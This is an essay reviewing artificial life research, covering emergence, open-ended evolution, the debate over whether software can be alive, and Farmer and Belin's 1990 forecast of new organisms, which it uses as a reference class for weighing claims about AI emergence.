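# Artificial Life's Claims of Emergence and What They Imply for Claims About AI

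## Artificial life, emergence and reference classes

Artificial life is a research field that studies life by building things that behave as living things do. Most of its practitioners write software, such as simulated creatures that feed, breed and mutate, which the field calls soft artificial life. Others build robots (hard) or try to assemble something like a cell from its molecules (wet). The field's founder, the American computer scientist Christopher Langton, defined it as "the study of synthetic systems that exhibit behaviors characteristic of natural living systems", in wording that Larry Yaeger, then at Apple, recorded at an early meeting. Yaeger (1990) wrote in *Artificial Life II Conference Report* that all the work rested on two assumptions: that researchers can capture the essential dynamics of living components, and that simulated components with those dynamics will behave like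 real organisms.

Artificial life works from the bottom up. Traditional artificial intelligence gave a program one central controller with a view of the whole situation. Aguilar, Santamaría-Bonfil and colleagues (2014) explain in *The past, present, and future of artificial life* that artificial life programs more often consist of many simple agents, each acting only on what is near it. Any order in the whole has to come from these local interactions, which is why the field's papers use the word "emergence" so often.

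Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether a successful artificial life program would be alive. Strong artificial life is the thesis that a suitable computer process would be. Weak artificial life is the view that such programs are only models or tools for studying life.

### The field from 1951 to 2026

By the usual account, the first formal model of artificial life dates from 1951. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know what a machine would need in order to copy itself. With Stanislaw Ulam, a colleague at Los Alamos National Laboratory, he devised the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state together, step by step, under one rule that depends only on a cell and its neighbours. Before anyone knew the structure of DNA, von Neumann worked out with paper and pencil a pattern that could build a duplicate of itself from a description stored inside it.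 At about the same time, the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli was running evolution experiments on military-grade computers, according to *Introduction to Artificial Life for People who Like AI* (Sinapayen, 2019). In 1984 Langton published much simpler self-copying loops, having dropped von Neumann's requirement that the pattern also be able to carry out any computation.

Langton then brought the scattered work together in a workshop at Los Alamos from 21 to 25 September 1987. About 160 scientists came, and their subjects included self-copying clays, strands of RNA, simulated foxes and rabbits, and molecular machines. Yaeger, who attended, recorded in *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM* (1987) that the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level intelligence in computers in 20 to 50 years, depending on whether it was to run on a supercomputer or a Macintosh. The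 second meeting, in Santa Fe in February 1990, drew about 340 scientists and, in Yaeger's words, "quite a number of journalists", whereas few journalists had come to the first.

MIT Press's journal *Artificial Life* followed in 1993. Public interest seems to have peaked a few years later. Aguilar and colleagues describe a search of Google Books in which the phrase "artificial life" suddenly becomes more common from 1986, peaks in 1997 and then levels off. Phrase counts are a rough gauge of interest, but the pattern fits what people in the field say. Sinapayen, who works in it, called the community "small but stable". The historical review *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) says that thirty years on the field is asking similar questions, still mostly in software, and is "somewhat more modest in its future predictions".

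Research on artificial life continues. The 27th Conference on Artificial Life met in Waterloo, Canada, in August 2026, according to Complexity Digest's *ALIFE 2026* (2026). Two papers shared the best paper prize, according to the organisers' page, ALIFE 2026 (2026). One dealt with how a host's partnership with organisms living inside it can limit the host's diversity and complexity. The other compared two neural network designs. In October, the new articles feed on the International Society for Artificial Life's website (2026) included an English translation of a 1954 paper by Barricelli.

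### Emergence

In the broadest sense of emergence, a system shows a pattern or ability that nobody wrote into its parts. This definition is too broad to be very useful, since even a filing cabinet has properties that none of its parts has. Philosophers have therefore tried to specify what else emergence requires. Their favourite test case is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised around 1970.

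Each cell in the Game of Life is either alive or dead, and one rule determines its state at each step. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive one step earlier. A living cell survives if two or three were, and otherwise dies. One arrangement of five living cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. On a screen it looks like a small creature crawling across the grid, although the rule contains nothing about movement or about anything larger than a cell and its neighbours.

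In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Bedau (1997) called a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule for the small parts, the starting position and any outside influences, but only by simulation, meaning that no formula gives the state without running the rule step by step.

A lone glider does not pass this test. Working through four steps by hand shows its cycle, and simple arithmetic then gives its position after any number of cycles, so we know that it moves 250,000 cells in a million steps. It is harder to predict whether a random scatter of living cells will soon produce a glider. Bedau gives two examples. In one, a glider was forming by step 26, and in the other none had appeared by step 115. Only running them could have told the two apart. The R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, also had to be run. It spreads outward in all directions and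 might have gone on growing for ever, but people ran it and found that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

Weak emergence in this sense does not depend on what anyone knows. A being that could calculate at any speed would still have to go through the steps. A proof supports this for the Game of Life. Conway showed that patterns on the grid can work as a general-purpose computer, so no procedure can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle.

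Real artificial life programs are messier than Conway's grid, as Bedau's second example shows. The physicist Norman Packard had built a simulated world in which agents look for food, guided by genes that mutate when the agents reproduce. Bedau and a colleague added a gene that set each agent's own mutation rate. Without selection, the rates wandered aimlessly. Under natural selection, they fell until they clustered between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, which in earlier runs had been the border between a frozen gene pool and a random one. At step 333,333 of one run, the experimenters scrambled every agent's food-finding genes. Mutation rates rose sharply while the population evolved the ability to find food again, then fell back, although the program had no rule that raised mutation rates when agents needed new strategies.

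Strong emergence is a much larger claim. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when the truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from the truths about the lower level. Gliders do not qualify, because they follow from the rule and the starting position. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. Bedau defines strong emergence slightly differently, as a property having causal powers of its own that do not reduce to those of the parts. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he could find no role for such properties in contemporary science.

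The behaviour of a computer program can only be emergent in the weak sense, since every state of the machine follows from its code and inputs. Weak emergence is easy to produce, and Bedau thought it rampant in complex systems of all kinds. So when researchers reported that something had emerged in their simulation, they were usually right, but the report alone settled very little. The problems came from their further claims, such as that the thing was alive or that more such things would keep emerging.

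"Weak" and "strong" mean different things when applied to artificial life and to emergence. Someone can believe that a digital organism is truly alive (strong artificial life) while holding that its life follows entirely from its code (weak emergence). Also, not everyone uses "emergent" in Bedau's sense. Chalmers counts a phenomenon as weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the low-level rules, so whether it is emergent depends partly on the observer. Researchers on language models call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

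### Open-ended evolution

The kind of emergence that mattered most to artificial life was open-ended evolution, in which behaviour appears that the programmer did not specify. Participants at the 1987 workshop had already found this hard to achieve. David Jefferson of the University of California, Los Angeles, showed a simulated ecology of foxes, rabbits and cabbages whose animals evolved by natural selection. But the programmer had to list in advance every gene an animal could have and what each gene did, so no behaviour outside the list could appear. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who bred branching figures on a Macintosh from 16 kinds of gene, had hit the same limit, which Yaeger called a "brick wall". People at the workshop said that the field needed a truly open-ended approach, but nobody could suggest one.

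Open-ended evolution keeps producing new adaptive forms and does not settle into a fixed or repeating state. The model is life on Earth, which has produced new kinds of organism for some four billion years and shows no sign of stopping. An artificial system has reached a plateau when it stops producing new kinds of forms, even if its individuals continue to mutate and die. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) cites uses of the phrase by Kristian Lindgren in 1991 and the ecologist Thomas Ray in 1996. By 2000, Bedau and others had listed the question of what is inevitable in open-ended evolution among artificial life's grand challenges.

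It is hard to say what counts as "new in kind". Arend Hintze built a very simple system that endlessly produces new entities, but they are all statistically much alike, and few people would call that open-ended in any sense they care about. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and five colleagues (2019) discuss the case and concede that their own criterion, "interesting" new kinds of entities and interactions, is vague and subjective. They list three other things a system might keep producing: improvements in its own capacity to evolve, changes of meaning (as when the keywords that describe an industry shift over time), and major transitions, in which creatures that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger creature that reproduces as a whole. A system can produce one of these without the others. An earlier workshop in York had concluded that no single test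 would be enough, and the seven colleagues could not agree on the best way to classify the kinds of open-endedness.

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) states that there "remains no rigorous definition of open-endedness" and proposes one. In *Transformational Novelty with an Automata Meta-Chemistry*, Adams, Blanco and colleagues (2026) still describe open-endedness in artificial systems as a goal. A loose definition makes it easy to announce open-ended evolution on thin evidence, and it also lets critics raise the standard whenever a system meets it.

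### Reference classes and the choice of cases

Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. The plan looks sensible, and the homeowner is 80% sure the kitchen will be finished on time. Then the homeowner learns that the firm finished only 5 of its last 20 kitchens on time. Those 20 kitchens are a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. The base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome in question, here 25%. The homeowner should now be less than 80% sure. How much less depends on how closely the new job resembles the old ones and how good the evidence about this particular kitchen is. For example, if the cabinets are already on the wall in week four, the other 20 kitchens matter much less.

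Artificial life researchers watched computer systems do things that nobody had programmed into them, and drew large conclusions. People now make similar claims of emergence about AI. If most of the earlier conclusions failed, how much should that lower confidence in the current claims?

The premise that artificial life's claims failed needs as much examination as the conclusions drawn from it. Some claims may have been refuted, but others may have gone untested or been narrowed to something that turned out to be true. One well-known forecast from 1990 covered the next fifty to a hundred years, so it cannot yet be counted as a failure. The common impression that the field quietly dropped its boldest claims can be checked against the published record.

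The cases are six claims from artificial life. They concern whether programs can be alive, the 1990 forecast of a new class of organisms, open-ended evolution in a system called Tierra, the "edge of chaos" as the place where complex behaviour arises, a statistical test for open-ended evolution, and a set of more limited findings from a platform called Avida. All six were prominent in the field and definite enough for later researchers to argue with in print, so there is some evidence of what became of them.

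The six claims are not a random sample. Prominent claims tend to be bold, and bold claims probably fail more often than modest ones, so choosing by prominence makes the field look worse than it was. The Avida findings bias the sample in the other direction, because they were included as claims that held. If five of the six had failed, that would not mean five-sixths of what artificial life researchers claimed was wrong.

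## The claim that computer programs could be alive

A year before the Los Alamos workshop, Langton wrote that he hoped to build computer models realistic enough to count as "examples of life themselves". The philosopher Eric Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, called such claims astonishing and listed about ten writers who had given them at least guarded support. Langton's argument, stripped down, is short:

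1. Whether something is alive depends on how its parts interact, and not on their material.
2. A computer can run a process whose parts interact in the same way.
3. So a computer process with the right organisation is alive, and is not just a model of something alive.

Langton made his fullest case in *Artificial Life*, an essay for the workshop's proceedings that appeared in 1989 and that he later revised. He began with machines. In the early twentieth century, logicians such as Alan Turing worked out what a mechanical procedure is without mentioning gears or wires. An adding machine can carry out the same steps with cogs or transistors, so it is defined by its "logical form". Langton thought the same would prove true of organisms, and he called this the main assumption of the field in a passage that *The logical mechanisms of life* reprints. The comparison with machines makes the assumption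 plausible but doesn't prove it. In 1988 he also proposed a thought experiment in which someone replaces an organism's molecules with other parts that interact in the same way. He argued that the result should be just as alive.

A computer has no fixed behaviour of its own. Given a complete description of another machine, it will behave as that machine. Langton thought of the computer as a habitat in which patterns of information live, much as bacteria live in a dish. He did not expect the computer itself to come alive, and he warned against saying that life "is" a computation. At the 1987 workshop, after the programmer Craig Reynolds had shown simulated birds flocking under three simple rules, Langton concluded that "the part that is artificial is not the life, but the materials".

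### The loops as a test case

Langton's own self-reproducing loops are a good test of the argument because they are simple enough to follow completely. They exist on a grid whose cells have eight possible states, compared with 29 in von Neumann's design. A loop is a small square ring with a short arm, like a letter Q, and a train of signals circulates inside it. Where the arm leaves the ring, each signal splits into two copies. One continues around the ring, and the other travels to the tip of the arm, where it acts as an instruction to lengthen the arm or turn left. Four rounds of the same instructions build four sides. The arm then runs into itself and closes, with a set of signals already inside, and the two rings separate. The process takes 151 steps. A loop with no free space around it loses its signals and becomes an empty shell, so a colony grows like coral, active at the edge and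 inert in the middle.

The signals serve as instructions at the tip of the arm and as data to be copied at the junction. Von Neumann had worked out that a self-reproducing machine must use its description in both ways, and biologists later found that cells do the same with DNA. So the loops share an important feature of their organisation with living things. The copying is also real, because the first pattern in the computer's memory has produced a second.

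But the loops do little else. They don't feed or repair themselves, and they don't evolve either, because every copy is exact. Someone could accept all of Langton's argument and still say the loops lack the right organisation. The argument needs a list of what the right organisation includes, and Langton had none. In 1988 he wrote that the field's nearest equivalent to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation, was "I'll recognize life when I see it".

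Von Neumann wrote that describing self-reproduction in purely logical terms had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half, because it left out how real molecules make up the parts. Langton quoted this and replied that which half matters more depends on the question. For anyone asking how lifelike behaviour arises from simple interacting parts, he thought the logical half was the more interesting one. This is a fair defence of using computers to study life, but it does little to support the claim that the things in the computer are alive, since the missing half might be what makes something alive.

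### From many materials to none

The philosopher Elliott Sober discussed the claim at the second artificial life meeting, in 1990, in a talk that Cambridge University Press later reissued as *Learning from functionalism* (2010). Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, so pain could occur in a brain or in something built quite differently. Langton's view of life is similar. Sober objected that functionalism supports less than strong artificial life needs. Living things may well be able to consist of many different materials, but it doesn't follow that life is a matter of computation.

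Sober illustrates the gap with a bridge. Engineers use a computer to calculate what will happen to a bridge under stress, but nobody thinks the computer is a bridge. People have built bridges from stone, steel and rope, but every bridge needs some material that holds up the traffic. Life could be like this too, in which case silicon organisms would be possible but organisms in software would not.

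### Simulation and realisation

Howard Pattee, a theoretical biologist who contributed to the same 1989 proceedings as Langton, argued against the idea that running the right process in a computer reproduces the organisation of a living thing. He distinguished simulations, which use symbols to stand for something else, from realisations, which perform the function itself. Improving a simulation does not turn it into a realisation. A paper dart flies despite being a poor model of an airliner, but a flight simulator stays on the ground however accurately it calculates the airflow over a wing.

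Olson and Bedau disagree about how far Pattee supported the claim that computer programs could be alive. Olson counts him among the guarded supporters, because he asked why life should need a non-symbolic environment when nobody insists that it needs the Earth's. Bedau cites the same paper for the view that it is ridiculous to call a computer simulation literally alive. The two readings are closer than they look, because Pattee thought that organisms emerging in an artificial environment might count as realisations only if they could make measurements, that is, classify their surroundings for themselves. He did not think that lifelike behaviour on a screen was enough. He later wrote in *The Physics of Symbols* that "physics-free" models of life are so abstract that direct evidence for them is hard to find, and that they apply to living and lifeless systems alike.

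The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad put the objection more bluntly, and he already knew Langton's answer to it. In conversation, Langton had asked him to imagine a computer loaded with the state of the Earth when life began, together with the right evolutionary mechanisms. The program evolves microbes, then mammals, and eventually simulated versions of Langton and Harnad having the same conversation. Langton asked how anyone could doubt that the virtual life was real if the virtual biosphere lacked no property of the real one.

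Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, granted that everything in the real biosphere could have a counterpart in a program, but denied that this would make anything in the program alive. He argued that a counterpart of a property is not the property itself. A computer model of the solar system can predict where the planets will be for centuries, but nothing in it has mass or moves. It contains symbols that people can consistently interpret as moving planets. Virtual organisms are likewise symbols that people can interpret as alive, and they are "no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot". Harnad thought artificial life in other materials, which he called synthetic life, was possible, even if it worked on radically different principles. He ruled out only purely computational life.

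One reply is that computers are physical too. The philosopher Brian Keeley, whom Olson quotes, insisted that a computer is a "very down-to-earth physical system" whose physical properties produce the behaviour in question. This is true, but a computer simulating a furnace is just as physical, and it won't heat a house the way the furnace it simulates would.

A better reply is that simulating some processes amounts to carrying them out. A simulated calculator that adds 2 and 2 has really added them, and a simulated chess player can really beat someone at chess. Langton's loops belong with these cases, since copying a pattern in a simulation is copying a pattern. So Harnad's furnace analogy works only if life is like heat rather than arithmetic. To decide whether it is, we need to know what being alive consists of.

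### Metabolism

In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science at the University of Sussex, listed the properties that people usually mention when they explain what life is: self-organisation, emergence, autonomy, growth, development, reproduction, adaptation, responsiveness and metabolism, with evolution as a possible addition. A defender of strong artificial life can argue that nearly all of these are abstract, so a program could really have them. Metabolism is the obvious exception, and whether a program could have it depends on what the word means.

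In its weakest sense, metabolism is dependence on energy. Langton and Thomas Ray, who built the evolving digital world Tierra, pointed out that programs meet this definition, since virtual creatures disappear when the computer loses power. But a volcano also depends on energy, so this can't be what biologists mean by metabolism.

A stronger sense of metabolism requires each individual to have its own supply of energy, which it collects and uses up. Many artificial life programs include creatures that grow hungry and tired, but their energy is a number that the program raises and lowers. Boden pointed out that some robots have real energy supplies of their own. Around 1950 the neurologist Grey Walter built two wheeled "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which moved around on battery power and went to recharge when it ran low. In this sense of metabolism, they have a better claim to being alive than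 any software does.

In biology, metabolism means that an organism uses matter and energy to build and repair its own body. It makes its own molecules, stores energy in chemical form, and gets rid of waste. No program does this, however elaborate its virtual chemistry. Boden's example was *Creatures*, a computer game whose "norns" had genes, a small neural network for a brain, and a biochemistry of 255 chemicals that modelled digestion, toxins and antibodies. The game's main designer, Steve Grand, regarded the norns as primitive forms of life, and some players mourned when one died. Boden objected that a norn contains no actual glucose. She concluded that "metabolism is necessary and strong A-Life is impossible", and she ruled out robots as well because a robot does not build its own body.

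The obvious response is to drop metabolism from the list. Definitions change, and Boden herself was willing to consider adding evolution, which is hardly part of the everyday idea of life. But she argued that biology and biochemistry keep confirming that metabolism is central, and that the only reason to drop it is a prior belief that life is abstract, which is the point in dispute. Her argument shifts the burden of proof onto Langton's side, but it doesn't quite settle the question, because all the organisms biologists have studied come from one planet, and Langton's point was that we can't tell from a single example which features of life are essential.

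Boden's objection does defeat another of Langton's arguments. In 1992 he wrote that any definition broad enough to cover all known biological life would also cover certain computer processes. But a definition that requires a self-built, self-maintained body covers elephants, oaks and bacteria without covering any computer process. Langton complained that biologists changed the definition of life whenever somebody satisfied it. That may sometimes have been true, but metabolism was not a late addition. It is the first function of life listed in the dictionary entry that Langton later quoted.

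### Which thing is alive?

Even if all these objections fail, there is still Olson's question of what exactly the living thing would be. If it is a pattern of information, like a program considered apart from any copy of it, then it can't change, but living things grow and die. If it is an electrical process in the computer, then by the same reasoning an elephant's metabolism is a living thing in addition to the elephant, so there are two animals wherever we thought there was one. If it inhabits a virtual world of its own, then it is hard to say why programmers create such worlds and novelists don't, or why Tolkien didn't create real hobbits.

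That leaves a physical object inside the machine, a spidery thing of metal and silicon that dies when the program stops. Olson thought this the most defensible version, strange but "not obviously absurd". But it fits the loops badly. A loop is a compact ring on the screen, but neighbouring cells of the grid may sit far apart in the computer's memory, and the operating system can move them without changing the loop. If there is an organism there, the physical arrangement of its parts makes no difference to what it does. Olson showed that the people who said programs could be alive had not worked out what they were claiming. This doesn't prove that a program can't be alive, and he did not say it did.

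### What became of the thesis

Not all artificial life researchers believed that programs could be alive, and many supported weak artificial life from the start rather than moving to it later. Boden reported in 1998 that many researchers disputed the idea of living programs, and that Langton's aim "cannot be ascribed to A-life in general". An article in Times Higher Education described strong artificial life as the often unspoken belief of one strand of the research.

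About a decade after his original manifesto, Langton conceded in *A New Definition of Artificial Life* that there "remains a fundamental problem" with the strong claim. An artefact that reproduces, responds and adapts is not necessarily alive, just as a black object is not necessarily a raven. He proposed that researchers study "animate" objects, which can be more or less animate, and leave aside for now whether they are alive. A machine that reproduces without metabolising or growing would count as somewhat animate, which seems about right for the loops.

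Later in the same essay, Langton came back to a version of the strong claim. He now thought that artefacts lack a purpose of their own, which living things get from a long history of reproduction and natural selection. If people build machines that copy themselves and then evolve, the descendants could acquire purposes that no designer gave them, and Langton believed they would be a new form of natural life. Unlike the 1989 argument, this one requires a process to have the right kind of history as well as the right organisation. The loops would not qualify, because they only ever make exact copies.

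Langton left the Santa Fe Institute in the late 1990s, gave up his work on artificial life and has published no research since. He seems to have published no retraction, and the essay on a new definition ends optimistically, so his departure may not have been an admission of defeat.

After 2000 some people still took the strong thesis seriously, though fewer seem to have asserted it outright. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, described two deadlocks: nobody could say what life is, and the belief that computation could produce it "remains a matter of faith". He also thought that artificial systems were quickly acquiring more of the properties people intuitively associate with life. Silverman and Bullock (2004) left the definition of life to others and considered programs as scientific tools, asking when observations of a program could settle a factual question about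 nature. When Bedau surveyed the debate a few years later, the people he cited for the view that artificial life software is genuinely alive were Langton in 1989 and Ray in 1992.

This is decent evidence that people stopped pressing the claim, but there is much less evidence that the claim is false. Langton predicted in 1988 that humanity would be able to create life by the end of the century. At least in software, that prediction was not generally considered fulfilled. *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (Chu and Ho, 2007) found "no convincing example" of a living system in a computer, but it also found no hard arguments that life could not be a computational process. The missed deadline counts against Langton's timing, and somewhat against the idea that researchers were close to the necessary understanding, but it can't show that no program could ever be alive.

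The critics made predictions too. The biologist Francisco Varela (1997) wrote that all functionalist approaches to life would fail and that simulations could only ever be a help. He called this a falsifiable consequence of his theory. Nobody has clearly falsified it so far, but it's unclear what would. If one side called a program alive, the other could dismiss it as a very good simulation, even if they agreed about everything the program did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the lack of progress on defining life as frustrating, and without a definition, probably no experiment could test the thesis.

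The claim also has a new advocate, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas. In his 2024 book *What Is Life?*, he again defined life by function rather than material and, following von Neumann, treated reproduction as a form of computation. He drew support from experiments in which self-copying programs arose from random code.

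## The 1990 forecast of new living organisms

The boldest forecast from artificial life is in *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution*, in which Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin (1990) wrote that a new class of organisms was likely to emerge within fifty to a hundred years, between 2040 and 2090. People would design the first of these organisms, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. They would be alive "under any reasonable definition of the word". Farmer and Belin expected this to be the most significant event since human beings appeared, with effects that could exceed those of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons. Because the forecast has dates, it should be easier to check than a claim that an existing program is alive.

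Farmer was a physicist at Los Alamos, where he had helped start a complex systems group in 1988, and Belin was a lawyer. They wrote the paper for a symposium marking the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's sixtieth birthday. Gell-Mann had asked the speakers where their efforts would lead in fifty to a hundred years, and Farmer and Belin took their range from his question rather than calculating it. They ended by admitting that they had been deliberately provocative and that their vision might be wrong. The version published in 1991, in the proceedings of the second artificial life meeting, kept the same range.

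Farmer and Belin expected several routes to the new organisms: software, genetic engineering, chemistry from scratch, and machines that build copies of themselves. A NASA study group had concluded that 100 metric tons of equipment on the moon would be enough to start a growing population of aluminium-mining machines. Farmer and Belin thought commercial incentives made artificial life unavoidable, whether or not scientists studied it.

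They also expected it to change very fast. A giraffe that stretches its neck does not have longer-necked calves, although the naturalist Lamarck thought it would. Human culture does work in Lamarck's way, since people pass on what they have learned, and it changes much faster than bodies do. If an organism could edit its own genome, its descendants' bodies would change just as fast. It could decide that its offspring would do better with longer necks and make the change itself.

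### Eight criteria and a computer virus

Farmer and Belin needed some account of life that did not depend on carbon, and they offered eight properties:

1. A living thing is a pattern in space and time, and not a particular piece of matter. Most of a person's cells are replaced many times in a lifetime.
2. It reproduces, or at least its relatives do. (Mules are alive.)
3. It stores a description of itself, as organisms do in DNA.
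4. It has a metabolism, or uses another organism's, as viruses do.
5. It responds to its environment.
6. Its parts depend on one another, so it can die.
7. It keeps its form under small disturbances.
8. Its lineage can evolve.

They considered adding growth to the list but decided against it because garbage dumps also grow. They called the list "far from adequate" and thought that things could be more or less alive.

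Their main example was the computer virus, which in 1990 usually spread on floppy disks. A virus is a pattern on a disk, it copies itself, and its code serves as its self-description. It uses the computer's electricity somewhat as a biological virus uses a cell's metabolism. It detects new disks and infects them, and deleting a few of its instructions can stop it from working. It therefore has six of the eight properties. It falls short on the last two because almost any random change to the code destroyed the virus, and new varieties appeared mainly because programmers wrote them. Farmer and Belin concluded that computer viruses were not fully alive, but they thought somebody would eventually create one that could evolve far beyond its original form.

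The fourth property is lenient. Boden required an organism to build and maintain its own body, so she would not count a program's use of a computer's electricity as a metabolism. Her definition seems reasonable, and a program could meet all eight criteria without satisfying it. The claim that the new organisms would be alive under any reasonable definition is therefore much more likely to be true of those produced by the carbon-based routes than of software.

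Laboratory programs had much the same weakness as viruses. In VENUS, Steen Rasmussen and colleagues' simulated world, short programs competed for computer memory and for a "resource" that arrived steadily. When the resource was plentiful, simple self-copying programs appeared from a partly random start. Langton had found cellular automata with sturdy self-copying patterns. But Farmer and Belin acknowledged that neither system had evolved "beyond a fairly simple level of complexity". They thought this was probably the central problem in the field. Thomas Ray's Tierra soon became the best-known attempt to solve it.

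### The hardware estimate

Farmer and Belin thought hardware was the easy part to predict, and they used the human brain as a generous upper limit on what artificial life would need. Their estimate goes like this:

- A brain has about 10^10 neurons, and each switches at about 100 bits per second. Multiplying the two gives 10^12 bits per second.
- Computing power had grown about 1,000-fold every twenty years, which is a doubling roughly every two years.
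- On that curve, computers would match the brain by about 2025.

Elsewhere in the paper they gave the date as 2030, when they expected computers to be a million times as powerful as in 1990. They did not say which computer they started from. At that rate, power would grow about 180,000-fold in the 35 years to 2025, so the starting machine must have handled about six million bits per second. That was the speed of a modest desktop computer, far slower than the supercomputers of the day.

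The estimate's best feature is that the date depends little on how powerful the brain is. If the brain is 1,000 times as powerful as assumed, the date is only twenty years later, because computers gain another factor of 1,000 in that time. In a 2024 interview for Lux Capital's *The Orthogonal Bet*, Farmer put the number of neurons at 80 billion, eight times the figure in the paper. On the 1990 curve, this delays the date by six years.

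By its own measure, the forecast more than came true. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI work that went on sale in 2022, performs nearly 10^15 simple calculations per second, which would cover even the thousand-fold error. The measure is crude, since it treats a neuron as a single switch and ignores its thousands of connections. In a 2020 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not enough to match what the brain does, given the right software, but he could not rule out that far more would be needed.

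This success is weak evidence about whether new organisms are coming. Farmer and Belin thought it quite possible that the computers of 1990 could already simulate the essential information processing of a bacterium. If so, hardware was no longer the obstacle when they made the forecast.

### The fork on software

The obstacle was software, because ordinary programs break when changed slightly, whereas living things tolerate small changes and sometimes improve because of them. Farmer and Belin wanted software that could learn from experience, write other programs, pursue goals in poorly specified surroundings and "add onto itself" in response to its own needs.

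They thought artificial life should fully emerge by about 2050 if the field lacked only a few broad theoretical breakthroughs. If it needed many small, specialised discoveries instead, everything could be delayed significantly. They leaned towards the first possibility, but gave no argument for it and did not estimate how long the delay would be. The confident headline therefore depends on a guess about which kind of problem the field faced. The writer Vernor Vinge made a similar division a few years later in *Technological Singularity*. He expected the software for human-level intelligence to take many false starts even after the hardware was ready.

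Part of the software that Farmer and Belin forecast now exists. Language models routinely write programs from descriptions in ordinary English, and people use them as agents that run the code, read the error messages and try again until they reach the goal. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, comes especially close to what Farmer and Belin had in mind. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the next round starts from the best versions. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and one of the programs it improved is used to train Gemini models.

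But people choose AlphaEvolve's problems, write its tests and pay for its computers. If they stopped, the evolution would stop too. Farmer and Belin treated writing programs and evolving freely as parts of one problem, but a system can write programs very well without evolving freely. Language models learned to program mostly from human-written code, which is neither of the routes artificial life researchers were working on.

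Self-sustaining evolution in software still seems to be in the future. The self-copying programs that Agüera y Arcas discussed on the podcast *Preposterous Universe* exist inside a simulation that people run. *Towards Origins of Virtual Artificial Life* (Stepney, 2025) lists software among the "potential" materials for life. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) worried about digital agents that would reproduce and find their own energy, but he did not present them as already existing. He recommended engineering standards to keep machines from harvesting energy from their surroundings, and containment plans like those for epidemics.

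### Genomes and the organic route

Farmer and Belin thought it "quite possible" that scientists would be able to sequence the entire human genome by 2000. The Human Genome Project announced a working draft in June 2000 and a finished version in 2003, and other researchers closed the last substantial gaps in 2022. The forecast was good, though slightly early if "entire" means without gaps.

They expected reading genomes to be easier than understanding them. They also thought computers would have to help, because genes affect one another and it is hard to tell what a given change will do. The prediction about computers was perceptive. In September 2025 Brian Hie, Samuel King and colleagues at the Arc Institute in California announced that they had used AI models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. IAI's *A new form of life has just been designed in a lab* called the result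 the first synthetic species designed entirely with AI.

The viruses reproduce and could evolve. But the researchers modelled them closely on a natural virus, and the viruses need living bacteria to copy them. Farmer and Belin placed viruses about midway between the living and the nonliving. Counting these viruses as the new class of organisms would be a stretch, although they are better candidates than anything in software because they have the same chemistry as natural viruses.

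### The score in December 2026

| Part of the forecast | Date given | Score | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing the human genome | 2000 | Partly met | Draft in 2000, finished version in 2003 |
| Hardware comparable to a brain | About 2025 | Met, on their measure | Single chips far exceed 10^12 bits per second, and also the higher figure implied by the neuron count Farmer gave Lux Capital |
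| Programs that write programs and pursue goals | None | Met, though people set the goals | Language-model agents; AlphaEvolve |
| Self-sustaining evolving software | About 2050, if a few breakthroughs are enough | Still open | Hossaini treats it as a future danger |
| A new class of living organisms | 2040 to 2090 | Still open | The virus genomes that IAI reported are the nearest candidates |

The scores for the separate parts of the forecast can't be combined into one grade. The two parts with firm early dates were extrapolations. Computing power had grown steadily for decades, and sequencing meant doing faster what biologists could already do slowly. Evolving software had no such trend to extend, because in 1990 nobody had a measure of how far artificial evolution had come. So the accuracy on hardware and genomes should add only a little confidence in the headline forecast of new living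 organisms.

The headline forecast can't be counted as a failure yet either. If the new organisms were due between 2040 and 2090, Farmer and Belin would have expected them to be absent in 2026. On a looser reading of "within", the organisms could arrive at any time up to 2090. Suppose someone with that reading gave the forecast a 50% chance of being right in 1990 and, if it was right, thought the organisms equally likely to arrive in any year from 1990 to 2090. After 36 years without them, that chance should fall to about 39%. These starting numbers are invented, but under most reasonable choices the organisms' absence so far would be some evidence against the forecast and much too little to reject it.

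The forecast may be hard to judge even in 2090. Farmer and Belin wrote that the "easy answer" to when artificial life would arrive was that it already had, in the form of computer viruses and genetically engineered bacteria. By that standard, the forecast had come true before they made it. A stricter test would require organisms of human design that reproduce and evolve without people's help. But they pointed out that plenty of natural organisms cannot live without other species, so they might have rejected this test as too strict. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) concerns a different kind of dependence. It reports on an essay in which the biologists Michael Hochberg and Paul Rainey consider whether people and AI could come to evolve as a single unit. It is unclear whether Farmer and Belin would have counted such a unit as a new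 class of organisms.

In *The Second Law of Organization*, Farmer (1996) again expected computers to pass the brain's raw processing power by 2025. He also foresaw a world of "cyberintelligences and superintelligent humanlike beings", which he thought was "a hundred years at the maximum" away. His emphasis had moved from organisms that reproduce to machines that think, but he was no less confident.

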